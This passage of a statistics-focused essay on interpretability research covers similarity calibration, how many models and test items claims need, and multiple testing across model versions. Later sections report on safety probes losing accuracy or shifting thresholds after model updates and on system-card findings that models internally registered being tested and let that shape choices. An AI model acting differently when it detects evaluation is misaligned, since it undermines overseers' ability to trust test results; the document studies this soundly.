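To correct for both biases, Gröger and colleagues compare each score with scores from shuffled data:

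1. Calculate the similarity of every pair of layers and record the highest value, T_obs.
2. Shuffle the order of the samples in one model, so that the activations for one picture line up with those for an unrelated caption. Use the same shuffle in every layer.
3. Calculate all the layer pairs again and record the new highest value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times.
5. Set the threshold τ at the 95th percentile of all the recorded values, including T_obs.

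The p-value has the same form as in the random-network test. The calibrated score is

T_cal = max( (T_obs − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

This formula assumes a similarity measure with a maximum of 1. Suppose two small models have a similarity of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50, and two large ones have a similarity of 0.70 with a threshold of 0.65. The calibrated scores are 0.20 and 0.14, so the apparent increase with size becomes a decrease.

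Shuffling keeps each model's width, depth and activations, and breaks only the link between the two models' samples. Using one shuffle for all layers also preserves the similarity between neighboring layers, so the search for the highest-scoring pair of layers is as likely to find a high score by chance as it is in the real analysis. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the highest score doesn't work, because the score still rose with depth when Gröger and colleagues tried this on noise.

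The method assumes that the samples are interchangeable, so if the data contain groups, such as several questions about one passage, the shuffle has to preserve that grouping. It takes little compute. Gröger and colleagues could calibrate a full comparison of two models in a few seconds on an old graphics card.

Shuffling and random networks control for different things. Random networks that read the same text may have similar activations because the text itself has structure. Shuffling would destroy that similarity, so it would count as real under a shuffle control even though neither network had learned anything. Gröger and colleagues found a calibrated CKA of zero for unrelated random networks with shared inputs, but those inputs were random noise. Applying the shuffle to Usama and Chang's random networks would show how much of their 0.864 score comes from width and how much from the shared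 text.

### What survives calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the MIT analysis with 1,024 captioned pictures and 204 pairs of vision and language models. The table shows the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models.

| Measure | Type | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Global | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a correction for width | Global | 0.65 | −0.01 |
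| Procrustes (fit after the best rotation) | Global | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbors, k = 10 | Local | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbors, k = 100 | Local | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The global trends shrink greatly, while the local ones hardly change. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models converge on shared local neighborhoods (which samples are close to each other). They found the same pattern for video and text.

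Width doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. The version of CKA in the second row already removes the width bias, yet it has a trend of 0.65 until calibration also accounts for the search over layers.

All 204 pairs are significantly more similar than shuffled data on both kinds of measure, and most have the lowest p-value that 500 shuffles allow. So vision and language models do share some global structure, but there is little evidence that they share more of it as they improve.

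Even the loss of the trend is less certain than it looks in the table, because the 204 pairs contain only 12 language models from three families. With 12 independent models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.45 would be −0.17 to 0.81. The choice of vision models also affects the result. On a subset with only four of them, the correlation for the RV coefficient, which is identical to linear CKA on centered data, fell from 0.92 to 0.31. The contrast with the local measures is more convincing than any single number, because both kinds of measure use the same models.

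An uncalibrated score can be badly misleading. One variant of CKA, set to respond only to very close samples, gave raw values near 1.0. After calibration they fell to about zero, and most pairs were no more similar than shuffled data. The neighbor measures still found agreement, so Gröger and colleagues conclude that the models agree on which samples are neighbors but not on how close they are.

### How local is the agreement?

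The ten nearest neighbors among 1,024 samples are the closest 1%, which may not be very local. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by searching for neighbors among more samples. A vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbors with 1,024 samples, but 0.8% with 15 million. The 0.8% overlap is still far above chance, but pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept an overlap of 35% to 62%.

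When Koepke and colleagues increased k with the data so that it always covered the closest 1%, the overlap stayed stable. The two kinds of model therefore seem to agree on broad categories, such as cars or animals, but not on which car is most like another. Calibration could not have revealed this limit, because the overlap among 1,024 samples is real, even though it does not show agreement on fine detail.

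Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the original trend predicts newer language models, using 55 models in total. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the trend did worse than predicting the new models' average similarity. It partly held when they measured capability with HellaSwag, a commonsense test, or by how well the models predict Wikipedia text. Even the local trend may depend on how one measures capability.

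*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) questions the word "local" for a different reason. CKA compares numerical similarities across the whole dataset, while nearest-neighbor measures compare only which samples are nearby, so the two differ in more than scale. The paper introduces a global measure that also does not compare distances. For each model, it links all the samples into one network with the shortest possible total length, called a minimum spanning tree, and then counts the links that two models share.

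After the same calibration, this overlap was significant in all 204 pairs and generally rose with model size. You and colleagues then gave a shared link less weight the more its length differed between the two models. When a 1% mismatch cut a link's weight by almost two thirds, both the local and the global measure kept less than 6% of their original scores. A stricter rule has to lower the score, but the trend with model size also weakened. They conclude that models converge on relations between samples at both scales, and much less on distances.

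The evidence for global convergence is weaker than the evidence for the difference between relations and distances. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each sample to its nearest neighbor, and these links make up at least half of the tree. The new measure's rank correlation of 0.968 with mutual nearest neighbors is therefore unsurprising. Counting only the other links would be a better test of global structure. The main analysis also reuses the benchmark and the 204 pairs from the February study, so it adds a new measure but little new evidence about other models.

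The MIT group's reaction is known mostly second-hand. According to *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), a news article from Brbić's university, EPFL, Brbić's team contacted the MIT researchers before publication, and Brbić called their response "very constructive". Koepke and colleagues thank Isola for openly discussing their disagreements. Neither source reports what the MIT researchers think of the specific objections. In January 2026, before the reanalysis appeared, Isola told Quanta Magazine that cases where models converge are more compelling than cases where they may not. However, apparent convergence is compelling only if it disappears when the same measure is applied to shuffled data.

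## How many models, seeds and test examples a claim needs

Shuffled data and random networks can show whether an effect is an artifact. How far a researcher can generalize a real effect depends instead on how many models they test and how much the effect varies between them. Each of the five kinds of claim needs a different number of models.

### The variance of an average gain

Suppose a researcher compares a new probe with an old one in M models, fits the probes with S probe seeds in each model, and scores both on the same n test statements. Let τ² be the variance of the true gain between models, σ²_seed the variance from the probe seed, and σ²_item the variance per statement. If these act independently, the variance of the average gain is

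Var = τ²/M + σ²_seed/(M·S) + σ²_item/(M·n)

Adding models shrinks all three terms, while adding seeds or statements shrinks only one. The between-model variance τ² also includes the effect of the pretraining seed, since most public models have only one training run.

Suppose the gain has a standard deviation of 0.03 between models, about as much as DoLa's effect on accuracy varied in the steering retest. Suppose also that the probe seed adds a standard deviation of 0.01, and that the choice of 200 true and 200 false statements gives the gain in one model a standard error of 0.016, as in the earlier example of two probes with correlated errors.

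| Models | Statements per model | Probe seeds | Standard error of the average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 1 | 0.0112 |
| 10 | 1,600 | 1 | 0.0103 |
| 10 | 40,000 | 10 | 0.0096 |
| 20 | 400 | 1 | 0.0079 |
| 40 | 100 | 1 | 0.0071 |

Using 100 times as many statements and 10 times as many seeds reduces the standard error by 15%, while doubling the number of models reduces it by 29%. The first and last rows both use 4,000 measurements in total, but the standard error in the last row is more than a third lower.

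Setting up another model takes work, though, so 40 models with 100 statements each may not be the best plan. If adding a model takes as much work as running c statements, the best number of statements per model is (σ_item/s)·√c, where s combines the standard deviations for the model and the seed. With the values above and c = 1,000, that is about 320 statements.

Miller describes the same kind of diminishing returns for benchmarks where a model's answers are partly random. In one example, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

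The formula treats item noise as independent between models, but researchers usually test every model on the same statements. If a statement that favors the new probe in one model also tends to favor it in others, this part of the noise doesn't average out over models. If half of the item variance is shared in this way, the standard error in the first row rises from 0.0112 to 0.0155. Doubling the number of models lowers it only to 0.0136, whereas using 1,600 statements lowers it to 0.0116. Extra statements therefore stop helping early only if different statements favor the new probe in different models.

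Linguists have long known that treating a small sample of words as if it were the whole language can produce misleading results. *Robust Estimation of Population-Level Effects in Repeated-Measures NLP Experimental Designs* (Benito-Santos, Ghajari and Fresno, 2025) recalls a 1973 example by Clark in which two researchers make this mistake. They test the same hypothesis with different samples of 20 words, and both get significant results, but the results contradict each other.

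### How many models an average needs

To detect a true average gain of δ in 80% of studies, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, a researcher needs roughly

M = (1.96 + 0.84)² · s²/δ² = 7.85 · s²/δ²

models, where s is the standard deviation of the measured gains. For s = 0.03 and δ = 0.02, this gives 18 models. The formula assumes that s is known in advance. A t-test has to estimate it from the same models, which adds about two, so the answer becomes 20. The table gives the number of models for a t-test:

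| Standard deviation between models | Gain of 0.05 | Gain of 0.02 | Gain of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 3 | 7 | 20 |
| 0.03 | 6 | 20 | 73 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 52 | 199 |

These figures are minimums because they leave out measurement noise. With 400 statements and one probe seed per model, that noise raises s from 0.03 to 0.035. The number of models needed then rises from 20 to 27 for a gain of 0.02, and from 73 to about 100 for a gain of 0.01.

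Miller uses a formula of the same form to calculate how many questions a benchmark needs. Detecting a difference of three percentage points between two models takes 969 questions under Miller's assumptions. Writing a thousand questions is feasible, but few research groups could test 73 unrelated language models, so an average gain of 0.01 will usually be undetectable unless the effect varies very little across models.

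A study with 12 models would detect a true average gain of 0.02 only 56% of the time if the standard deviation of the gain across models is 0.03. Smaller studies also overestimate the effects they detect. With five models and the same standard deviation, the observed average gain has to reach about 0.037 to be significant, almost twice the true value. If journals and researchers favor significant results, published gains will be too large on average.

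Significance tests can give odd results on very small samples, as *What to do if N is two?* (Fries and Maris, 2021) shows for neuroscience experiments with two animals. The same arithmetic applies to models. If a probe gains 0.10 in one of two models, a t-test is significant only if the gain in the other is between about 0.085 and 0.117. A gain of 0.15 in the second model would make the result non-significant, because it increases the estimated spread more than the average. A two-sided sign test, which uses only the direction of each gain, can't reach p < 0.05 with fewer than six models.

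Planning also requires a value for s, and small pilot studies estimate it imprecisely. If ten models show a standard deviation of 0.03, the 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from 0.021 to 0.055. Detecting a gain of 0.02 could then take from 11 to 61 models.

For a claim about a training recipe, pretraining seeds replace models in these formulas. For example, the gender-bias correlations that Sellam and colleagues measured in 25 pretraining runs of BERT suggest a standard deviation of about 0.15, so estimating the average to within 0.1 would take about 12 runs. Finding rare failures can take more. If one run in five is an outlier, as in the largest PolyPythias models, a researcher needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

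### How common an effect is

If the new probe's true gains over the old one follow a bell curve across models, with an average of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.03, the new probe is worse in a quarter of models. An effect can also be common when its average is zero. In *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021) simulated 50 people from a population in which effects went in both directions and averaged zero. With enough trials per person, 32 of the 50 had a significant effect, and the estimated prevalence was 62%, with a 96% interval from 47% to 76%.

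A claim about most models depends on the one-sided 95% lower bound on g, the share of models with the effect. If all M tested models show the effect, the bound is the value of g that solves g^M = 0.05. For 12 independent models, the bound is 78% if all 12 show the effect, 66% if 11 do, and 56% if 10 do.

These bounds depend heavily on the models being independent. If the 12 models come from four families, and models within a family always agree, the result amounts to four successes out of four. The bound is then 47%, which is too low to support the claim that most models have the effect.

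Some successes may also be false positives. Fries and Maris allow for this by solving

0.05 = [α + (1 − α)g]^M

where α is the false positive rate of the test in each model. With α = 0.05, the bound for 12 of 12 falls only slightly, to 77%. But if any AUROC above 0.5 counts as success, as in the study by Bao and colleagues, α is about 0.5 and the bound is 56%. Two successes out of two give a bound of just 18%, and three out of three give 34%. Fries and Maris conclude that a replication in a second animal, which their field traditionally requires, adds very little information about the population.

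The number of test statements matters more for counting how many models show a gain than for estimating the average gain. With 400 statements, a true gain of 0.02 is only 1.25 standard errors, so a test in one model would detect it about a quarter of the time. With 2,000 statements the power is 80%, but even if all 12 models had the gain, all 12 tests would detect it only 7% of the time. Raising that to 89% requires 99% power in each model, or about 4,700 statements. Ince and colleagues define prevalence as the share of the population that would test positive in a specific experiment, because some individuals may have effects too small for that experiment to detect.

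### The effective number of models

Most sets of models lie somewhere between full independence and one result per family. For n models in families of m, with a correlation of r between the effects in two models of the same family, the effective number of models is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

The formula follows from the variance of a sum. Each model contributes its own variance plus its covariance with the m − 1 others in its family, so the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be if the models were independent. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) call this kind of ratio the Moulton factor in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists.

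For 12 models in four families of three, with r = 0.6, the factor is 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.2 and the effective number of models is 12/2.2, or about 5.5. A correlation of 0.6 means that 60% of the variance between models comes from differences between families. For instance, family averages might have a standard deviation of 0.023, and models within a family a standard deviation of 0.019 around their family's average.

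Testing more sizes from the same families soon adds little. With r = 0.6, four families count as at most 4/0.6, or about 6.7, independent models, no matter how many sizes are tested, and 40 models from those families already count as 6.3. Detecting an average gain of 0.02 takes about 15 families of three, or 45 models, compared with 20 unrelated models.

The same formula helps explain Miller's finding that the correct standard error on the reading test DROP is about three times the naive one. DROP has about 16 questions per passage, so a ratio of three implies a correlation of about 0.5 between questions on the same passage. The ratio is only 1.1 on RACE-H, another reading test, partly because it has fewer questions per passage (about three) and partly because their correlation seems lower, around 0.1. The correlation can therefore differ a lot between similar datasets, and it may differ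 as much between kinds of interpretability result.

### Tools for few and related models

Clustered standard errors are the usual remedy for related data. The researcher assigns each model to a family and assumes that families are independent, but makes no assumption about how models within a family are related. The formula adds up the errors within each family before squaring them, so errors in the same direction make the standard error larger.

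The method is reliable with many clusters, but interpretability studies rarely include more than a handful of model families. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that there is "no magic number" of clusters. Depending on the data, 20 may be enough or 200 may be too few. Clusters of very unequal size are a particular problem. In one simulation where a single cluster held half the data, tests at the 5% level rejected a true null hypothesis almost half the time, even with 201 clusters. A study with ten Llama models and one model from each of several other families has a milder version of this problem.

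Comparing two kinds of model is also risky when all the examples of one kind come from the same family. MacKinnon and colleagues report that the standard error can then be too small by a factor of five or more. If every reasoning model in a study is a Qwen, for example, researchers can't separate the effect of reasoning training from the effect of being a Qwen.

When families are the same size, a simple way to test an average gain is to average within each family and run a t-test on the family averages. With 12 models in four families, a standard deviation of 0.03 and r = 0.6, the 95% confidence interval is typically ±0.041, compared with ±0.019 if the models are treated as independent. For more complicated analyses, MacKinnon and colleagues recommend a jackknife, which leaves out one cluster at a time, and a bootstrap designed for clustered data. They also suggest showing the estimate with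 each cluster left out, so readers can see whether one family accounts for the result.

Mixed-effects models describe the relations explicitly. For probe gains, one might write

gain = average + family effect + model effect + statement effect + noise

and estimate the variance of each part. Fitting this to gains, and not to the two probes' scores, avoids a common mistake. A mixed model of the scores that lets only each model's overall level vary would treat the gain as identical in every model, and its standard error would then be too small.

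Benito-Santos and colleagues used mixed models to compare English and Spanish in sexism detection. They tested nine models under six conditions, using English, Spanish and multilingual versions of three designs (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT). Six separate t-tests, each with only two degrees of freedom, would have had a 27% chance of at least one false positive. A mixed model has the advantage of using all the conditions at once, but three designs are still a small sample. The true standard deviation across designs could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate, so the study supports conclusions about these designs much better than conclusions about language models in general.

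*Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (Hagmann, Meier and Riezler, 2023) uses mixed-effects models to split the variance of evaluation scores into parts due to test sentences, training settings and unexplained noise. A pilot study of this kind would supply the values for the variance formula and show whether to use further compute for more seeds, statements or models.

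The multi-bootstrap by Sellam and colleagues handles models and test items together. To apply it to probe gains:

1. Draw M models at random from the M tested, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw n statements from the test set in the same way, and use them for all the drawn models.
3. Calculate the average gain, using the same models and statements for both probes.
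4. Repeat many times and use the spread of the results as the uncertainty.

The method uses the same resampled statements for every model, so it accounts for item noise that the models share. Sellam and colleagues proved that it works for large samples when the score is an average over items, and they expect the same for AUROC. They designed it for pretraining seeds, which are independent draws. With public models, one should resample whole families, and the small number of families then becomes a problem again. A bootstrap over four families gives an interval only about half as wide as the t-test interval computed from their averages.

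Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn more generally against relying on the central limit theorem (CLT) for small samples. The theorem justifies bell-curve error bars when samples are large. They simulated benchmarks with 3 to 100 questions and checked how often the intervals contained the true accuracy. The usual 95% intervals did so 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow, as were clustered standard errors on small sets of grouped questions.

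Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from a prior (a range of plausible values) and update it with the data. If a method succeeds on 12 of 12 models, the usual interval has zero width, but a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior runs from 75% to 99.8%. The Wilson interval, a good non-Bayesian alternative for independent yes-or-no results, gives 76% to 100%. When questions were grouped, only a Bayesian model that included the groups was accurate at every sample size.

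The main simulations somewhat favored the Bayesian methods because the data came from the distributions those methods assumed. When Bowyer and colleagues changed the distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the usual ones. But with only four model families, the result depends noticeably on the prior for the spread between families. A researcher could base that prior on earlier studies and show how the result changes with a wider prior.

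Miller recommends error bars based on the central limit theorem, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that these work for benchmarks with thousands of questions. An interpretability study may well have thousands of test statements but almost never thousands of models. Bowyer and colleagues' warning about small samples therefore applies to the number of models even when the test set is large.

### The case for one model in depth

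One model is enough for some claims. Fries and Maris give the example of a talking dog, where nobody would ask for a second one before publishing. They recommend that journals accept studies of one animal, since a second adds little, and that researchers save larger samples for questions that need them. Similarly, a single model that hides its knowledge of being tested would disprove the claim that models never do so.

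Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, defend a long tradition in psychology of making many measurements on a few people. Researchers in this tradition treat each person as a complete experiment and each additional person as a replication. Smith and Little argue that larger samples don't fix weak measurement, weak theory or poor experimental control. Instead of running a standard probe on 20 models, interpretability researchers could use the time for controls, causal tests and better data on one model. Close study of DoLa, for example, exposed its scoring error.

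Averaging can also hide an effect that every individual has. In another simulation by Ince and colleagues, all 20 people had a brain response, but its timing varied across people. The average was not significant at any time point, even though tests within each person found strong effects. Similarly, if every model represents a property but at a different depth, an average over models at one fixed relative depth might show little, although a careful study of any one model would find the property.

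Small samples work well in psychology when people are much alike in the process under study, as they often are in basic perception. Steering results vary too much between models to assume that models are similarly alike. Researchers also have to choose the model before they know the results. A researcher who tests 12 models at the 5% level and reports the one that works has a 46% chance of finding at least one significant result when no effect exists. Requiring p < 0.004 for each model would correct for testing 12 of them.

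*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how attention heads help to resolve ambiguous words, analyzed Pythia-14M in detail, repeated experiments on the model's other pretraining seeds, and then repeated the full analysis on Pythia-410M. This design can show whether a finding is specific to one training run or model size, but not whether it holds outside Pythia. The paper names other model families as a next step.

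Sometimes the population of interest is a single model. A developer who wants to monitor a particular deployed model needs a probe that works in that model, and results from 20 other models are at best a reason to try it.

### Models that nobody sampled at random

All the formulas for several models assume that the tested models are a random sample, or at least resemble one. Trott points out that they aren't a random sample, because developers build and release models for commercial or research reasons, not to cover the range of possible designs. Researchers then tend to pick the popular ones.

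Psychology has the same difficulty. *Remarkably reproducible psychological (memory) phenomena in the classroom* notes that many studies rely on whichever undergraduates are available and never define the population those students are meant to represent. Psychologists still use significance tests, but the results are harder to interpret.

Testing more models doesn't remove the bias from testing only popular ones. Suppose the average gain is 0.01 higher in popular models than in the population a researcher has in mind, and the standard deviation between models is 0.03. With ten popular models, a 95% confidence interval contains the population average about 82% of the time. With 100, that falls to 8%, because the interval is narrower but still centered about 0.01 too high.

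Several kinds of inference remain valid despite the objection. A claim limited to the tested models requires no assumption about how those models were sampled, and its error bars need to cover only variation across test items and seeds. Researchers can also define a population they can list, such as all open base models from 1 to 70 billion parameters in a public repository on a given date, and draw families from it at random. If such a list has 60 equally relevant models and researchers test 30 at random, the variance from sampling models is half what the usual formula gives, and testing all 60 removes it.

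A complete list of models still wouldn't include future ones. *Beyond p values* (2016) illustrates this problem with an imaginary country whose ten inhabitants all take part in a survey. There is nobody left to generalize to, unless one regards the ten as a random sample from a hypothetical population of future inhabitants. Miller similarly treats test questions as draws from an infinite, unseen set. This assumption is harder to defend for models, because developers change designs and training methods deliberately. An interval calculated this way is better read as a minimum, because the uncertainty would be at least this large even if the models were a random sample.

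Trott also considers the objection that automated tools could make generalization unnecessary by letting researchers analyze each new model. This is often right for probes, because refitting one takes little time and a direct test in the new model is better evidence than an average over old ones. But refitting requires labeled data and access to the model, so it can't help anyone who has to plan before the model exists.

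### Numbers for each kind of claim

Support for a scaling law depends on the range of model sizes tested as well as their number. The standard error of a fitted slope is s/√Σ(x − x̄)², where x is the logarithm of the parameter count and s is the scatter around the line. Suppose AUROC rises by 0.05 with each tenfold increase in size, s is 0.03, and the sizes are spread evenly over a hundredfold range. Detecting the slope with 80% power then takes about ten sizes in one family, more than any family in this literature has. Two families of five sizes each would also be enough, but only if the slope is the same in both.

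Variation between models limits how precisely one can predict a method's gain in a new model. If the gains have a standard deviation of 0.03, the 95% prediction interval typically narrows from ±0.091 with five models to ±0.064 with 20, and no number of models can narrow it below ±0.059. The average gain therefore needs to be more than 0.06 before one can confidently expect any gain in a new model. Without assuming that gains follow a bell curve, one needs 19 earlier models from the same population for a 95% chance that the new model's gain will exceed the lowest of theirs.

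The table assumes independent models, a between-model standard deviation of 0.03, a 5% significance level, and 80% power unless it lists another figure. The numbers of statements apply to two probes with AUROCs near 0.70 whose errors correlate at 0.8. If the models are related, the number needed for averages and shares is roughly the number in the table multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r.

| Claim | Models needed | Test statements per model |
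|---|---|---|
| A gain of 0.02 exists in a given model | 1 | About 2,000 |
| At least half of models have it | 5 of 5 succeed | About 4,700 (99% power in each model) |
| At least three quarters have it | 12 of 12 succeed | About 4,700 |
| At least 90% have it | 30 of 30 succeed | About 4,700 |
| The average gain is positive, if it is really 0.02 | 20, or 27 with 400 statements each | 400 or more |
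| The average gain is positive, if it is really 0.01 | 73, or about 100 with 400 statements each | 400 or more |
| AUROC rises by 0.05 per tenfold increase in size | 10 sizes in one family, or 5 in each of two with the same slope | Enough to keep the total scatter near 0.03 |
| The next model's gain will exceed the lowest so far (95% chance) | 19 | The same number in every model |

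## Testing the same finding on one model version after another

A developer can test a prediction about the next model as soon as that model exists, and again on every later version. Ten versions give ten results, but whether those results all concern the same claim depends on what the researchers carried over from one version to the next.

### Unchanged, refitted and redesigned probes

| Practice | What stays the same | What a good score shows |
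|---|---|---|
| Apply the old probe unchanged | Weights, layer and threshold | This particular probe still works |
| Refit the probe | The recipe, including the rule for choosing a layer | The recipe still works, given new activations and usually labels |
| Redesign the probe after seeing new results | Only the goal | Some probe works in the new version |

A developer can apply an old probe unchanged to a new model version only if both versions' activation vectors have the same number of dimensions, and doing so makes sense mainly if the new version was trained from the old one. Wu and Wei, whose scaling laws predict probe error, assume that developers will refit the probe.

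Redesigning a failed probe is often sensible, but it starts a new series of tests. The test items that exposed the failure also influenced the new design, so a fair score requires new items. If researchers redesigned the probe three times over ten model versions, ten good scores would show that they could find a probe that worked for each version, but not that the same method worked for all ten.

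### Do unchanged probes survive an update?

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's instruction-tuned version and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained on a stronger model's outputs. AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027. Refitting the probes still helped, raising AUROC from 0.926 to 0.951 in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B.

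Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found far more failures. Duan trained four kinds of probe on two models and tested them after 12 kinds of update. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1 to 3% of cases, while fine-tuning with adapters (small sets of added weights) did so in 43 to 54%.

Duan's 95% interval for ordinary adapters, 40 to 47%, assumes that 720 results are independent. But they come from only 24 combinations of model, probe task and adapter, each repeated for six layers and five probe seeds. Counting each combination once widens the interval to about 26 to 63%. That is still well above the rate for quantization, though results from these two models are weak evidence about others.

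The two studies agree more closely than their headline figures suggest. Tsatsos used XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words. Duan's XSTest probes were the most stable of the four kinds, with large drops in 8% of cases, compared with 57% for probes that detect personal information. The choice of token may also matter, since Duan read only the last token and Tsatsos averaged over the last eight. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that probes reading the tokens of a text changed little after post-training, while probes at the final position, where the model forms its answer, transferred only partly.

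When a probe trained on an earlier model version fails on a later one, the information is often still decodable. In the 42 cases Duan checked, refitting the probe recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. But in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), an unchanged probe fell from 0.864 to 0.714 as a model underwent reinforcement learning on coding, and a refitted one still fell to 0.792, so refitting removed only about half of the loss.

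A monitor also needs a threshold, and AUROC doesn't depend on one. If an update raises every prompt's score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but more harmless prompts cross the threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured this effect over 16 public updates. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept it fixed. After the update from base Mistral-7B to its instruction-tuned version, the probe flagged 15.12% of harmless prompts, up from 1.01%, while its AUROC fell by only 0.0058. In another update, the share of harmful prompts the probe caught fell from 74% to 37%, again with almost no change in AUROC.

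Shire and Kim could repair the false-positive rate by resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts, without new labels. This doesn't guarantee that the probe catches as many harmful prompts as before. The need for a new threshold also means that a probe's weights can still work on a new model version when the monitor, which depends on both the weights and the threshold, does not.

### What system cards report

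Developers publish system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a new model. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gives 95% confidence intervals for many tests of behavior, but its findings about the model's internals are qualitative. An AI investigator read short descriptions translated automatically from the model's activations, and Anthropic lists the recurring themes, such as internal references to a grader that the prompt never mentioned. The activations came from an earlier training snapshot, so applying these findings to the released model means claiming that they hold for another version.

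The same card includes a good example of how to change a test partway through a series. The UK AI Security Institute asked models to distinguish its evaluations from real use, and switched to new prompts that brought out this ability better. It reported results on the new prompts for all five models, from 72% for Opus 4.7 to 95% for Opus 5. If it had compared Opus 5's score on the new prompts with the older models' scores on the old ones, the difference would have reflected the change in prompts as well as any change in the models.

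Anthropic has since quantified some internal findings. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the share of audit transcripts in which a judge found that a model's internal awareness of being tested had shaped one of its choices. The share was 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. The post criticizes the card's wording as unclear. If the transcripts are independent, the difference between 43% and 36% is statistically significant only with about 370 or more transcripts per model. Even then, the rise could come from the tool that reads the activations, if Anthropic refitted or improved it between versions.

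### False alarms in a long series

If a quantity has not changed, a test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Across ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Scores can mislead even when no one runs a statistical test on them. Suppose ten versions all have a true AUROC of 0.90, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.02. The lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors below the mean, so the lowest score will be about 0.87, and a chart of the ten scores will seem to show a regression in one version. Comparing each version only with its predecessor makes this worse, because both scores are noisy. The largest drop between neighbors will average about 0.04.

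### Five remedies on one series

Suppose instead that three of ten versions really are worse. The table shows an invented series in which the old level of 0.90 is known precisely and each score has a standard error of 0.02. The p-values are one-sided because only a drop matters.

| Version | True AUROC | Measured | p | Methods that flag a drop | Hierarchical estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.912 | 0.73 | | 0.899 |
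| 2 | 0.90 | 0.864 | 0.036 | Uncorrected | 0.873 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.905 | 0.60 | | 0.895 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.840 | 0.0013 | All | 0.860 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.921 | 0.85 | | 0.904 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.889 | 0.29 | | 0.887 |
| 7 | 0.85 | 0.855 | 0.012 | Uncorrected, Benjamini-Hochberg | 0.868 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.897 | 0.44 | | 0.891 |
| 9 | 0.85 | 0.849 | 0.0054 | Uncorrected, Holm, Benjamini-Hochberg, online | 0.865 |
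| 10 | 0.90 | 0.908 | 0.66 | | 0.897 |

**Bonferroni** divides the 5% level by the number of tests, here ten, so only p-values up to 0.005 count as significant. This keeps the chance of at least one false alarm in the series, called the familywise error rate, at or below 5%. It also lowers the power to detect a true drop of 0.05 from 80% to 47%.

**Holm's method** gives the same guarantee and never flags fewer versions. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, and stops at the first failure. Version 9 passes because its p-value of 0.0054 is below 0.05/9 = 0.0056. Version 7 is next and fails because its p-value is above 0.05/8 = 0.00625.

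**Benjamini-Hochberg** controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged versions. *False Discovery Control in Multiple Testing* (He, Gang and Fu, 2024) reviews the many methods based on this rate. Benjamini-Hochberg sorts the m p-values, finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most 0.05·k/m, and flags the k smallest. Here k is 3, since the third smallest p-value is 0.012, below the threshold of 0.015, so the procedure flags versions 4, 7 and 9.

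The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs all the p-values at once, though, and a developer can't wait for version 10 before deciding about version 4. Rerunning the procedure after each release can reverse old decisions. If version 9 had scored normally, the procedure would have flagged version 7 when it was released, then cleared it when version 9 was released, even though nobody had learned anything new about version 7.

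**Online methods** decide about each version as it arrives. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2023) starts with alpha-spending, which divides the 5% over an endless series of tests. Test number t could get a level of 0.05/(t(t + 1)), for example, because these levels add up to 0.05 over all tests. Version 4 passes at its level of 0.0025, but version 9's level is only 0.0006, and the levels soon become so strict that the tests detect almost nothing.

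Alpha-investing avoids this by earning back part of the budget with each discovery. It controls a close variant of the false discovery rate. The table uses a simple version:

1. Start with a budget of 0.05 and stake a fifth of the current budget, φ, on each test.
2. Flag the version if p is at most φ/(1 + φ).
3. After a flag, return the stake and add 0.05. Otherwise, the stake is lost.

By version 4 the budget is 0.026 and the level is 0.005. The test succeeds, which raises the budget to 0.076. By version 7 the budget has shrunk to 0.048 and the level is 0.010, which that version's p-value of 0.012 just misses. If that result had come directly after version 4, the level would have been 0.015 and the test would have succeeded. The outcome therefore depends on the order of the versions, which is unavoidable when decisions can't wait for later results.

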